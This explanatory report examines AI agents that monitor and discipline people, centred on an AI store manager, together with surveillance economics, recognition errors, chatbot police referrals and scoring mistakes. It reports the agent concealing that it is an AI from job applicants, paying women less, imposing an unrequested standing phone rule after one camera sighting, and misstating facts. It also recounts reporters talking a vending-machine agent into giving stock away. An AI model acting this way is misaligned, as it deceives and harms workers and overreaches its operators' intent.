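# AI agents that monitor, guide, reward and penalise people at scale

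## What it means for an AI agent to manage people's behaviour

AI agents can now do much of what a supervisor does: watch people, judge their conduct, tell them what to do next, and reward or penalise them for it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email, a bank card or a camera feed, to pursue a goal over many steps without someone prompting it each time. Employers, governments, online platforms and private individuals run systems that supervise people, though most of these systems do only part of the work. For example, the software may record and score people's conduct while a person decides what to do about the score.

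Software narrower than AI agents has managed people for decades. A speed camera measures a car's speed, compares it with the limit and triggers a fine. A ride-hailing app assigns trips to drivers and may suspend those whose ratings fall. In the workplace, researchers call this algorithmic management, meaning the use of software to do part or all of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. Surveys of employers find that it is widely used. Language models have made it possible to give a single system nearly the whole job of managing people, and the best-documented attempt is at a small gift shop in San Francisco.

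### Andon Market

Andon Labs, an AI research company, signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and handed it over to Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude model. Luna got $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. According to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026), Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card. The shop opened on 1 April 2026.

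Luna also hired the staff. It posted job adverts and held video interviews with its camera off. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes and that about half the applicants got an offer. Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked, because it reasoned that doing so would "confuse candidates" and put good ones off. It set wages too, and according to SUCCESS it paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired.

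It is hard to tell how much of this happened without people. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote that it mostly contacted suppliers, set prices, ordered stock and scheduled staff without human input. It said it took broken tools and strategic doubts to "the Board", apparently the lab's own people. On whether it could fire anyone, Luna wrote, "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly". These are a language model's claims about its own independence, so they deserve less weight than the logs would.

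In April 2026, NBC News reported the first episode of real supervision. As PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* retells it, Luna saw a worker on their phone through a security camera during a slow hour, then added stricter rules on phone use to the staff handbook. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded the lab, called the moment "dystopian". The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, counts the surveillance as a direct harm to workers' rights. That may be too strong, since shops commonly restrict phones and PYMNTS mentions no penalty for the worker. Luna's response was unusual because it made a standing rule for all staff after seeing one person on their phone once, at a time when this can hardly have hurt business.

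Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August, though 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of Time magazine's report, dates the firing to July. The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, Luna's handbook said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would trigger a formal written warning, and that repeated lateness could end in dismissal.

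For months, Stan reports, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no contractual step, and other staff recalled it telling them not to worry too much about lateness. TechFeed, in a Japanese digest of an article from The Decoder, adds that Luna formally logged only six of the seventeen late arrivals, and that on one shift the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026) describes a snack run on the company card that Luna first approved and then forbade, but the employee went anyway. On a later occasion, when nobody else was there to mind the shop, Luna sent the word "STOP".

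Luna had lost track of the handbook, which Petersson blames on the model's limited working memory. Someone at the lab eventually told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". Luna found the rule, noticed the pattern and proposed a formal warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, it agreed to dismissal only after the same person prompted it further and told it that the worker had already received warnings. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) notes that Luna had advised leaving the conversation to a person.

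Andon Labs describes this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. It would be more accurate to say that Luna recommended the firing after a strong hint. A manager who asks a deputy whether someone is really the right fit usually has an answer in mind. Barmann, who regards the whole shop as a marketing device for the lab, also thinks the humans led Luna to its decision. The lab later put the same case to other models, and the most advanced ones reached Luna's verdict while weaker ones hesitated more. This does not settle the matter, because if the reruns included the same prompts, they show how models respond to a superior's hint as much as how they judge lateness.

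According to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the lab told Time that its people step in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Under that policy, a lawful recommendation to dismiss someone would normally stand, so Luna would largely be making the decision. A single case in which the reviewers agreed doesn't show whether they would ever have refused.

The workers also had protections that few employees of a real AI-run business could count on. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The lab promised that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). It presents the shop as a way to find failures early, and the shop has produced some. After five months the bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186, and Luna's first suggestion for replacing the dismissed worker was a candidate who had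 missed the original interview.

The staff disagree about what working for the AI was like. One told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Others called the experience "nauseating and disgusting", according to Ynet. The staff is too small for either view to show how people in general would respond to an AI manager.

### The management loop

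The events in the shop follow the management loop, a repeated cycle of observing people, scoring what they do, guiding them, rewarding or penalising them, and adjusting the rules or methods based on the results. Much larger systems follow the same cycle. A score is a number or label that sums up a person's past behaviour or predicts their future behaviour. A sanction is a penalty for behaviour, such as lost pay, a fine, a ban or dismissal.

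| Step | At Andon Market | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Camera images, records of late arrivals | Luna, with large gaps |
| Score | Comparing the lateness with the handbook's rule | Luna, after the lab's prompt |
| Guide | Warnings, extra training, the "STOP" message | Luna |
| Reward or penalise | Wage rates; the dismissal | Luna set wages and recommended dismissal; people reviewed it and carried it out |
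| Adjust | Stricter phone rules in the handbook | Luna |

In the lateness case, the failure was between the first two steps. Luna had written the rule and had some of the evidence, but for months it did not connect the two. The snack run shows a different weakness. The guidance had no penalty behind it, and an employee chose to ignore it.

Two roles need names. The operator is the employer, government, company or individual on whose behalf the system runs, and the subject is the person whom the system observes, guides, scores, rewards or penalises. At Andon Market the subjects are the shop workers and the operator is Andon Labs. Luna is neither. Press coverage calls it the boss, which makes for a good headline but blurs responsibility, since the lab chose the goal, supplied the cameras and can switch the agent off. Luna is a persistent agent, meaning one that runs for weeks or longer and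 keeps records of the people it deals with. (That its records failed does not change the category, though it does affect how far anyone should trust it.)

Commercial systems usually leave one step to a person. Riley, for example, watches staff, evaluates their performance, and suggests feedback and bonuses for a manager to approve. GZERO Media's *Watching workers* cites a Forbes report that 100 American stores used it, including Dairy Queen, Taco Bell and Wendy's outlets. Whether such a system performs the full management loop depends on what the manager does with its suggestions. If the manager approves every bonus without reading the suggestion, the software is in effect setting pay.

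### From code as law to the hypernudge

The theory behind such systems predates them. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that four forces regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture (how the physical or technical world is built). In one of his examples, smoking, the law can forbid selling cigarettes to children, good manners stop a guest from lighting up at the table, price limits how many packs a smoker buys, and the strength of the nicotine affects how hard it is to quit. Online, the architecture is code. If a website requires a password, visitors without one cannot get in, whether or not they agree with the rule.

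A law usually lets people act and threatens them with consequences afterwards, and it needs police, courts or at least a neighbour willing to object to give the threat force. A technical barrier built into code prevents the act in advance, without anyone having to enforce it, and the people it stops may not know that anyone made a choice. Lessig worried about this on democratic grounds, because a government that gets companies to build its policy into their products can avoid the scrutiny it would face for passing a law.

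The lab automated the job of a supervisor, who reads a rule written in ordinary words and decides what to do about a breach. Luna used a great deal of discretion in that job, mostly in the worker's favour. Luna's handbook differs from code in Lessig's sense, such as an electronic lock that keeps latecomers out, because an employee could break its main rule on 17 shifts out of 23.

Much influence on behaviour involves no barrier or threat. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of influence nudging in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters people's choices, without banning any option or much changing economic incentives. It must also be easy to avoid. Examples include putting fruit at eye level in a canteen and enrolling employees in a pension by default while letting them opt out with a form. Thaler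 and Sunstein defended the approach as "libertarian paternalism", in which the planner steers people towards what they would themselves judge to be better but leaves them free to choose otherwise. The measured effects of nudges vary widely and tend to be modest in large field trials.

The definition excludes much of what a manager does. A reminder that a shift starts at ten is a nudge, but a written warning that can lead to dismissal is a sanction, or the start of one, because it makes the consequences of being late worse. Software can send both in the same friendly tone, so the worker may have to work out which one they have received.

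In *"Hypernudge"* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that data analysis makes it possible to personalise a nudge and change it continually as data about the person comes in. She called this a hypernudge. An ordinary nudge, such as the layout of a canteen shelf, is the same for everyone and stays fixed until someone changes it. Search results were a leading example of a hypernudge. Users can read any result, but hardly anyone goes past the first page or two, so whoever ranks the pages steers what people read. Yeung described three streams of feedback in such a system. The system refines the choices it offers each person in response to their behaviour. It sends the data back to the designer, who can store it and put it to other uses. It also adjusts what each person sees based on patterns across the whole population, so one person's clicks affect what others are shown.

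Yeung's objection was partly about power and partly about consent. Because the designer sees the whole system while the subject sees only a screen, the subject has trouble noticing the steering, let alone resisting it. A privacy notice at the start does little to fix this, because nobody can meaningfully agree to uses of data that will emerge only later. A defender of nudging can reply that every ranking has to put something first, and that a relevant first page serves users better than a random one. That reply works best when the operator and the subject want the same thing, and is weaker where the operator profits from keeping people on the page.

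The behavioural scientist Stuart Mills thought the concept needed a more precise definition, because if a hypernudge is just a very personal nudge, it is unclear where one ends and the other begins. In *Finding the "Nudge" in Hypernudge* (2022), he proposed treating the hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. On this view, a single well-targeted reminder is still just a nudge, and the hypernudge is the system that selects the reminder, monitors the response and tries something else. An auditor who examined the prompts one at a time might find each one mild, easy to ignore and well within Thaler and Sunstein's test, but would miss how much harder it is to escape a sequence that keeps returning in new forms until one works.

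Nudges, fines and dismissals all fit within the wider idea of algorithmic regulation. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, used the phrase approvingly in 2013 for government that sets a goal, measures results and keeps adjusting its rules, much as a spam filter does. Yeung defined the term more exactly and examined the idea more critically in *Algorithmic Regulation* (2018). Under her definition, it covers decision-making systems that manage risk or alter behaviour by continually generating knowledge from data about the people and things they regulate. These systems also refine their own operation, or prompt someone to refine it, to reach a goal fixed in advance.

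Yeung sorted these systems into eight types, according to whether the standard people must meet is fixed or adapts, whether monitoring reacts to breaches or tries to predict them, and whether enforcement is automatic or the system only recommends an action to a person. A speed camera that issues its own fines has a fixed standard, reactive monitoring and automatic enforcement. Luna adapted its standard when it rewrote the phone rules, reacted to lateness after it occurred, and only recommended the dismissal. The distinction between enforcing and recommending matters legally in California, where legislators have sought to stop employers from dismissing people based solely on a computer's output.

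### What language models add

Older software could manage only behaviour that a programmer had foreseen and turned into a number, such as keystrokes, parcels scanned or speed. A language model that also takes in images and speech needs much less preparation. Burger King has announced Patty, a chatbot in its staff's headsets that, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, tracks whether cashiers neglect to say "please" and "thank you". Detecting set phrases is a simple task, but an operator could as easily ask such a model whether a cashier sounded impatient and get an answer for every customer that day, though some of the answers might be wrong.

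The second thing an AI agent adds is the ability to write rules. Conventional software applies rules that people wrote and that only people can change. Luna wrote the attendance policy, enforced it loosely, and wrote a new phone policy in response to a camera image. In Lessig's terms, a single system took over work that a legislature, a police force and a court would divide between them. That work is divided because a rule-maker who doesn't also enforce the rules has less opportunity to write them with a particular person in mind.

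The agents can also hold a conversation, so the people they manage can explain a late bus or ask for an exception. That could make automated management more humane than a time clock, but it also gives people a way to manipulate the agent. PYMNTS recounts an earlier experiment in which Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Within days reporters had talked it into cutting every price to zero and giving away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red. A persuasive worker may likewise talk an agent out of a warning, while a quieter colleague with a better excuse still receives one.

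Agents also change the cost of close supervision. Supervisors' wages used to limit how many people an operator could watch and how closely. With an agent, the main added cost of watching one more person is computing. Andon Market is poor evidence of this, because its $38,814 fall in cash combines rent, stock, wages and the agent's commercial mistakes. The general reasoning is still sound, and it suggests that the largest change will come where supervision was never worth paying for, such as during a slow hour in the shop or on a routine phone call that no manager would have played back.

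An operator who replaces rule-based software with an agent can automate a wider range of tasks but gives up some consistency. A short script attached to a time clock would have flagged the worker's third late arrival and every one after it. Luna, despite its far broader abilities, missed a pattern of lateness that covered nearly three-quarters of the worker's shifts. It also wrongly told a reporter that the shop sold tea. Using ordinary code for counting and the model for reading and talking would avoid much of what went wrong with the attendance policy.

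### Four kinds of operator

The same loop can serve very different masters, and the differences decide what a subject stands to lose and whether the subject can leave.

An employer controls a worker's wages and job. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Fortune (2026) that employers can now build "dossiers" on workers, which they can use to punish people or to try to predict their behaviour. A worker can resign, but resigning means losing an income, so staying is weak evidence that the worker agrees to how they are managed. Employment law applies to an employer's decision whether or not software recommended it.

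A government can fine people, withhold benefits or restrict their movement without their agreement, and they cannot resign as they could from a job. Most legal systems require more of governments than of businesses, including reasons for a decision and some route of appeal. An agent that cannot reconstruct why it flagged a person is therefore less suitable for a tax office than for a shop.

Platforms fall somewhere in the middle. They rely on terms of service that users accept but seldom read, and their sanctions include bans, lower rankings and loss of earnings from posts or sales. Leaving is formally easy but expensive for a seller whose customers are all on one site. For a ride-hailing driver, the platform acts much like an employer, even if the contract describes the relationship differently.

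Finally, a person can be both operator and subject. StickK, a website founded by economists at Yale, lets users stake their own money on a goal such as giving up smoking and lose it if they fail. The user has asked for the penalty, which removes the most obvious objection. The arrangement is less simple when a company supplies the agent. An app that sells itself as a coach may time its prompts to increase its own use, and an exercise programme that a worker joins freely is different once the employer can see the results. It helps to ask who chose the goal and who can turn the system off. A smoker who uses StickK to quit has chosen the goal, while at Andon Market the lab chose the goal and can turn the system off.

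## How the systems observe people

An agent that manages people works from records, and other software has usually condensed those records several times before the agent reads them. In an invented example, a warehouse worker puts down a heavy crate, laughs and tells a colleague, "I'm not doing that again, I nearly died." A month later, an agent planning the rota finds a note that this worker refuses heavy lifting.

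### From event to record

An agent's sensors limit what it can know. A microphone can pick up a remark but not the weight of a crate. A camera that takes one still a minute misses nearly everything that happens between stills. A door system logs that a badge opened the door at 9:07, but not that the badge holder's bus was late. Gaps in a log also mislead, because people can easily assume that an unrecorded event never happened. Luna formally logged six of the worker's seventeen late arrivals, so anyone relying on that log would have undercounted them by almost two-thirds.

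Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. It usually drops the laugh, may attribute the words to the wrong person, and can add words. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran thousands of clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Nearly 40% of these additions were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. Newer models may make fewer of these errors. For images, a model writes a description such as "employee looking at phone", which fits both a worker texting a friend and one checking stock.

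Next, a model summarises the text. A 300-word summary of a day's 27,000 spoken words is about one-ninetieth of the original length, and the operator's instructions largely determine what it includes. A model instructed to find safety incidents might report the crate as a near miss, while one instructed to find attitude problems might report a refusal. Summarising also tends to remove qualifications such as "may have been joking", because they take up space.

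The operator also has to decide what to store. Audio is bulky and sensitive, so an operator may delete it after a few days and keep only the summary. That limits the damage from a leak, but a worker who disputes the summary then has no recording to prove it wrong.

Finally, the agent has to find the note again. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a persistent agent keeps older notes in files or a database and searches them. Many systems search by meaning. They convert each note into a list of numbers and fetch the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the query. A search for "heavy lifting" will find the supposed refusal but not the forty days on which the worker lifted crates without comment, because nobody wrote a note about them. Retrieval can also fail completely, as when Luna overlooked the attendance rule in its own handbook until someone at the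 lab told it to search.

### The cost of reading a working day

Someone who speaks for three hours of a working day at 150 words a minute says 27,000 words. That is about 36,000 tokens, the units in which models read text. In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens for text read by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and 40 cents per million for text it wrote. At those prices, reading a transcript of the day's speech costs 0.36 cents, and a 500-token summary adds 0.02 cents.

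Transcribing the speech costs far more than reading the transcript. Groq, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, charged 4 cents per hour of audio in 2025 for a fast version of Whisper, or 12 cents for the three hours. A camera that takes one still a minute produces 480 images over an eight-hour shift. Gemini uses 258 tokens for a small image, and if it writes 40 tokens about each one, the day's images cost about 2 cents.

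The table scales these figures to 250 working days and compares them with people paid $20 an hour.

| Task | One person, one day | One person, one year | A million people, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcribes three hours of speech | $0.12 | $30 | $30 million |
| Model reads and summarises the transcript | $0.004 | $0.95 | $950,000 |
| Model describes 480 stills | $0.02 | $5 | $5 million |
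| Person listens to three hours of speech | $60 | $15,000 | $15 billion |
| Person looks at each still for five seconds | $13 | $3,300 | $3.3 billion |

Listening to a million people would take 375,000 full-time staff. Software does this, including transcription, for about one five-hundredth of the cost. Prices change quickly, but even at ten times the 2025 rate, a year of reading by software would cost less than $10 a person.

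These figures leave out the cost of microphones, cameras and networks, which call centres and many shops already have. They also leave out the cost of people to check what the model flags. If the model flagged 1% of working days and a person spent ten minutes on each, a year of checking would cost about $8.3 million for a million subjects, almost nine times the bill for reading and summarising. Operators will therefore be tempted to cut the human checks. Cost would do little to prevent even the universal monitoring that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed.

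### Speech recognition across accents

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a 2020 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, which may have closed the gap.

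Speech recognition systems still make more errors with many accents than with standard ones. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it was wider again for the four newest systems.

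Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gap look larger than it would be for a typical accent. The comparison also mixes systems built for different purposes, and the newest dates from November 2025. Still, progress on standard American English clearly did not carry over to everyone. If a system's error rate is 10 points higher for one worker than for a colleague, the transcript of that worker's 27,000-word day will contain about 2,700 more mistakes. Many will be harmless, but if the system drops a "not", a warning can read as an admission.

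Speech recognition software sometimes misidentifies the language before it transcribes any words. According to *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026), Whisper correctly identified the language of every clip in Midwestern American English but only 61.4% of clips in Malaysian-accented English. The software tends to do even worse with languages other than English. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested eight models on psychiatric interviews in India, and nearly all made the fewest errors in English and the most in Kannada, a language of southern India.

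Speech recognition is more accurate when the system is trained on the kind of speech it will transcribe. *TRIDENT* describes work on Jamaican Patois in which a large version of Whisper had an error rate of 89%, while a smaller version trained on Patois speech had a rate of 30%. An operator could therefore test a system on its own staff's voices and retrain it before using the transcripts against anyone, though a 30% error rate would still be far too high for a disciplinary record.

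### Inferring emotion

Some systems also label people's emotions from the pitch and pace of their voice or the movements of their face. These labels are often wrong for natural speech. In a 2024 contest to sort podcast clips into eight emotions, Mingjie Chen and colleagues won with about 37% of clips correct, compared with about 12.5% for random guessing. A label counted as correct if it matched the one listeners had chosen, and nobody had asked the speakers what they felt. Newer models may do better.

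People also find it hard to label the emotion in a face. When Ali Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet (2017), a large collection of photographs for training software to recognise facial expressions, two people who labelled the same face agreed only about 61% of the time.

A more basic dispute is whether facial expressions reveal emotions reliably enough for any software to identify them. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers, who began with differing views, reviewed more than 1,000 studies for *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They found that angry people scowl less than a third of the time, and that people also scowl when concentrating or after hearing a bad joke. Software that detected every scowl would therefore miss most anger and mislabel some people as angry when they were only concentrating.

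In 2021, Alan Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to appear in similar situations around the world. This is the best evidence for the opposing view, and it suggests that expressions carry some information, although the network had learned its categories from human raters. But an employer would be judging an individual cashier, and an average pattern across millions of videos is weak evidence about one person on one afternoon.

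The errors may also affect some groups more than others. In 2018 Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial systems and found that both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players. One rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players.

The European Union has banned most uses of AI to infer emotions at work, partly because of doubts like these. An operator elsewhere could limit the system to recording what someone can check. For example, it could record that a cashier raised her voice, which a manager can check against the audio, rather than that she was hostile, which is an interpretation.

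### AI assistants as observers of their users

AI assistants also observe the people who use them, with the provider as the operator and the users as the subjects. Collecting the record takes almost no effort because users type it themselves, often in more detail than they would give a friend. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

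Many users learned in 2025 that OpenAI's staff might read their conversations. In the middle of a long blog post, the company disclosed that a small team reviewed the chats of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that the company might report these users to the police. Al-Sibai described the angry response in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, the chatbot directed suicidal users to helplines, and OpenAI did not automatically refer them to the police, out of respect for their privacy.

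OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. These systems include blocklists, AI models that look for signs of a violation, and software that compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. When they flag a conversation or account, trained staff read it in context, including earlier behaviour, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the person's other accounts, and users can appeal. For lesser breaches, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists warnings and limits on access. The company says it "may" tell users why they were sanctioned, but does not promise to.

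OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not named a target, a method or a time. Police can also request data from OpenAI. Under its policy for such requests (OpenAI, 2025), the company hands over data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

Parents who link their account to a teenager's cannot read the teenager's chats. OpenAI may notify the parents in rare cases, when both the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* adds that the system estimates which users are under 18 and automatically applies extra protections to them.

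Under its published rules in 2025, Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores its safety software gave them for up to seven. It could therefore still hold a score five years after deleting the conversation needed to check it.

OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026, the first full quarter for which it gave a figure (Rijo, 2026). Two hundred referrals is about one for every 4.5 million weekly users, based on February's user count. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to charges, how many proved groundless or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers.

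In one Florida case, other evidence strongly supported OpenAI's report to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a 25-year-old who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. After OpenAI alerted the FBI, local police found that the woman had saved many of his harassing messages. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

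The police in that case saw two months of his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. Rijo describes the same complaint in Brazil, where a farmer spent 54 days in custody on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. Seeing only one side can be badly misleading, because a threat typed in answer to "What does the villain say next?" means something different from one typed unprompted. Replies that encouraged a user would also matter to a court. OpenAI has the full exchange and could provide it.

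### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's decision not to call the police about a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, was the most heavily criticised. Its automated system flagged the user's account in June 2025. Staff reviewed the account and banned the user, but concluded they had seen no credible and imminent planning. In February 2026 the user, then 18, shot and killed eight people before taking her own life.

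O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria and that under the new criteria it would have referred the account to the police. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker was publicly named. The minister then asked the company to reassess the messages it had flagged over the past year, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

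Lawsuits followed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies. British Columbia also sued later in September, according to *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026).

According to OpenAI, its software detected the original account and a person reviewed the result. The criticism is therefore mainly about where the company set its threshold for involving the police, although its failure to detect the second account was a separate problem. We can't determine the right threshold from this case alone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other users wrote similar things in 2025, received the same ban and never hurt anyone, and a lower threshold would have sent the police to many of them too.

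### The privacy objection and the safety reply

Soon after the shooting, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed a lower threshold in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He argued that requiring companies to report more users would push them to watch everyone more closely, and could expose people to police investigations over private writing. He also saw no obvious limit to a reporting duty for chatbots, which could spread to almost everything people write because technology companies carry their emails, text messages and stored documents. He would judge a company by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require it to publish its criteria and the number of reports it makes.

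Monitoring can also have a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful acts because they think someone is watching. For example, a man frightened by his own violent thoughts may need to talk to someone, but he may say nothing if he expects the police to come to his door.

The reply on safety grounds is that providers already scan conversations, and once a reviewer has read a credible threat, keeping quiet protects the writer's privacy but may lead to someone else's death. Other professions accept limits on confidentiality for this reason. In its 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, the Supreme Court of California held that psychotherapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The comparison supports reporting clear threats, as in Florida. It gives less support to scanning everyone's conversations for threats, because a therapist knows the patient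 and can ask what a remark meant.

Assistants are gaining access to more than chat. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (September 2026) describes always-on agents that work across whatever apps a user connects. If a provider scanned the content of those apps in the same way as chats, it could examine messages from people who never agreed to use its product.

Canada's proposed answer is close to Geist's. Bill C-34, as the Parliament of Canada published it at first reading, would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Providers would have to tell a regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, how often they do so and in what circumstances. The Department of Justice Canada's assessment of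 the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), notes that the constitutional right to privacy protects people from unreasonable searches by the state, which leaves open how far it covers searches that a company makes on its own initiative. The reporting clause does not require providers to disclose how many of their referrals proved groundless, the most useful figure for judging whether the threshold for notifying the police is too low.

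## How observations become scores and accusations

OpenAI had to decide how alarming a conversation must be before the company calls the police. Any operator that acts on records must similarly decide how much evidence justifies treating someone as an offender. Software usually judges a record in one of two ways. A statistical model compares the person with past cases and outputs a probability, while a language model reads the record and assesses whether the recorded behaviour breaks a written rule.

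### Two routes to a judgement

To build a statistical model, an operator collects past cases with known outcomes, such as benefit claims that investigators found correct or incorrect. Each case becomes a row of numbers (age, income, days at the current address) with the outcome attached as a label. A training program searches for the combination of inputs that best separates correct claims from incorrect ones. For a new claim, the model outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which a score triggers action against the claimant. A false positive is a person the system flags for something they did not do, and a false negative is an offender it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more offenders.

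Such a model cannot measure dishonesty directly, so it uses proxies, which are measurable stand-ins. Its training label, "an investigator found an error", stands in for "this person cheats", although investigators find errors only in the files they open, and many errors are innocent. An input can also be a proxy for something the operator is not legally allowed to consider. For example, poor Dutch can indicate that someone was born abroad even if the data contain no birthplace.

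A language model can apply a rule without learning from past cases. The operator gives it the rule, such as Andon Market's on unexcused late arrivals, and the worker's record. The model can consider a message about a cancelled train, which a row of numbers would leave out. But the threshold now depends on how the model interprets "unexcused", and it interprets the word afresh each time. The operator can also ask for the probability that a worker broke the rule, but that figure means little until someone has checked it against outcomes, for instance by testing whether about 70% of the people rated at 70% had broken the rule.

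### Rare offences and repeated checks

Even an accurate system makes mostly false accusations if the offence is rare enough. Suppose 1% of a million people are offenders, and a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 offenders and 49,500 innocent people.

| | Offenders | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
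| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

The system classifies about 95% of people correctly, but only about 15% of those it flags are offenders. The cause is a low base rate, the share of the population with the trait the system is meant to detect. There are 99 innocent people for every offender, so a 5% false-positive rate produces more false flags than correct ones, even though the system detects most offenders. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

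A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. A review is not independent if the reviewer sees the score before opening the file. An independent test with the same error rates, applied to the 58,500 flagged people, would still flag 8,100 offenders and 2,475 innocent people, so about 77% of the remaining accusations would be correct.

A persistent agent checks the same people repeatedly, so it has more chances to be wrong about each of them. If it wrongly flags an innocent person on 0.1% of days, about 22% of innocent people will face at least one false accusation in a year of 250 working days (1 − 0.999^250). To keep that figure below 1%, the daily error rate would have to be about one in 25,000.

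This calculation assumes that errors are independent, like coin tosses, and they often aren't. If speech recognition regularly misinterprets one worker's accent, that worker will get more of the false flags. In the extreme case, a workforce of 10,000 innocent people would still produce ten false flags a day, but the same ten people would be flagged every day. Acting only after three flags in a month protects people well against random errors, since an innocent worker would have less than a one in 600,000 chance of getting three in 22 working days. It doesn't protect the ten workers whom the system wrongly flags every day, and their repeated flags will look like strong evidence against them.

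### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96% for the poorest families, and reclaims any excess later. In 2013 the tax authorities began scoring applications with a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The developers compared past correct and incorrect applications, and the model gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score. The family's payments stopped during the review.

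The worst damage came after a parent was flagged. The authorities could reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own contribution. If they had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt exceeded €3,000, they assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused repayment in instalments. The fraud team had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, so it had a financial reason to let doubtful accusations stand. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

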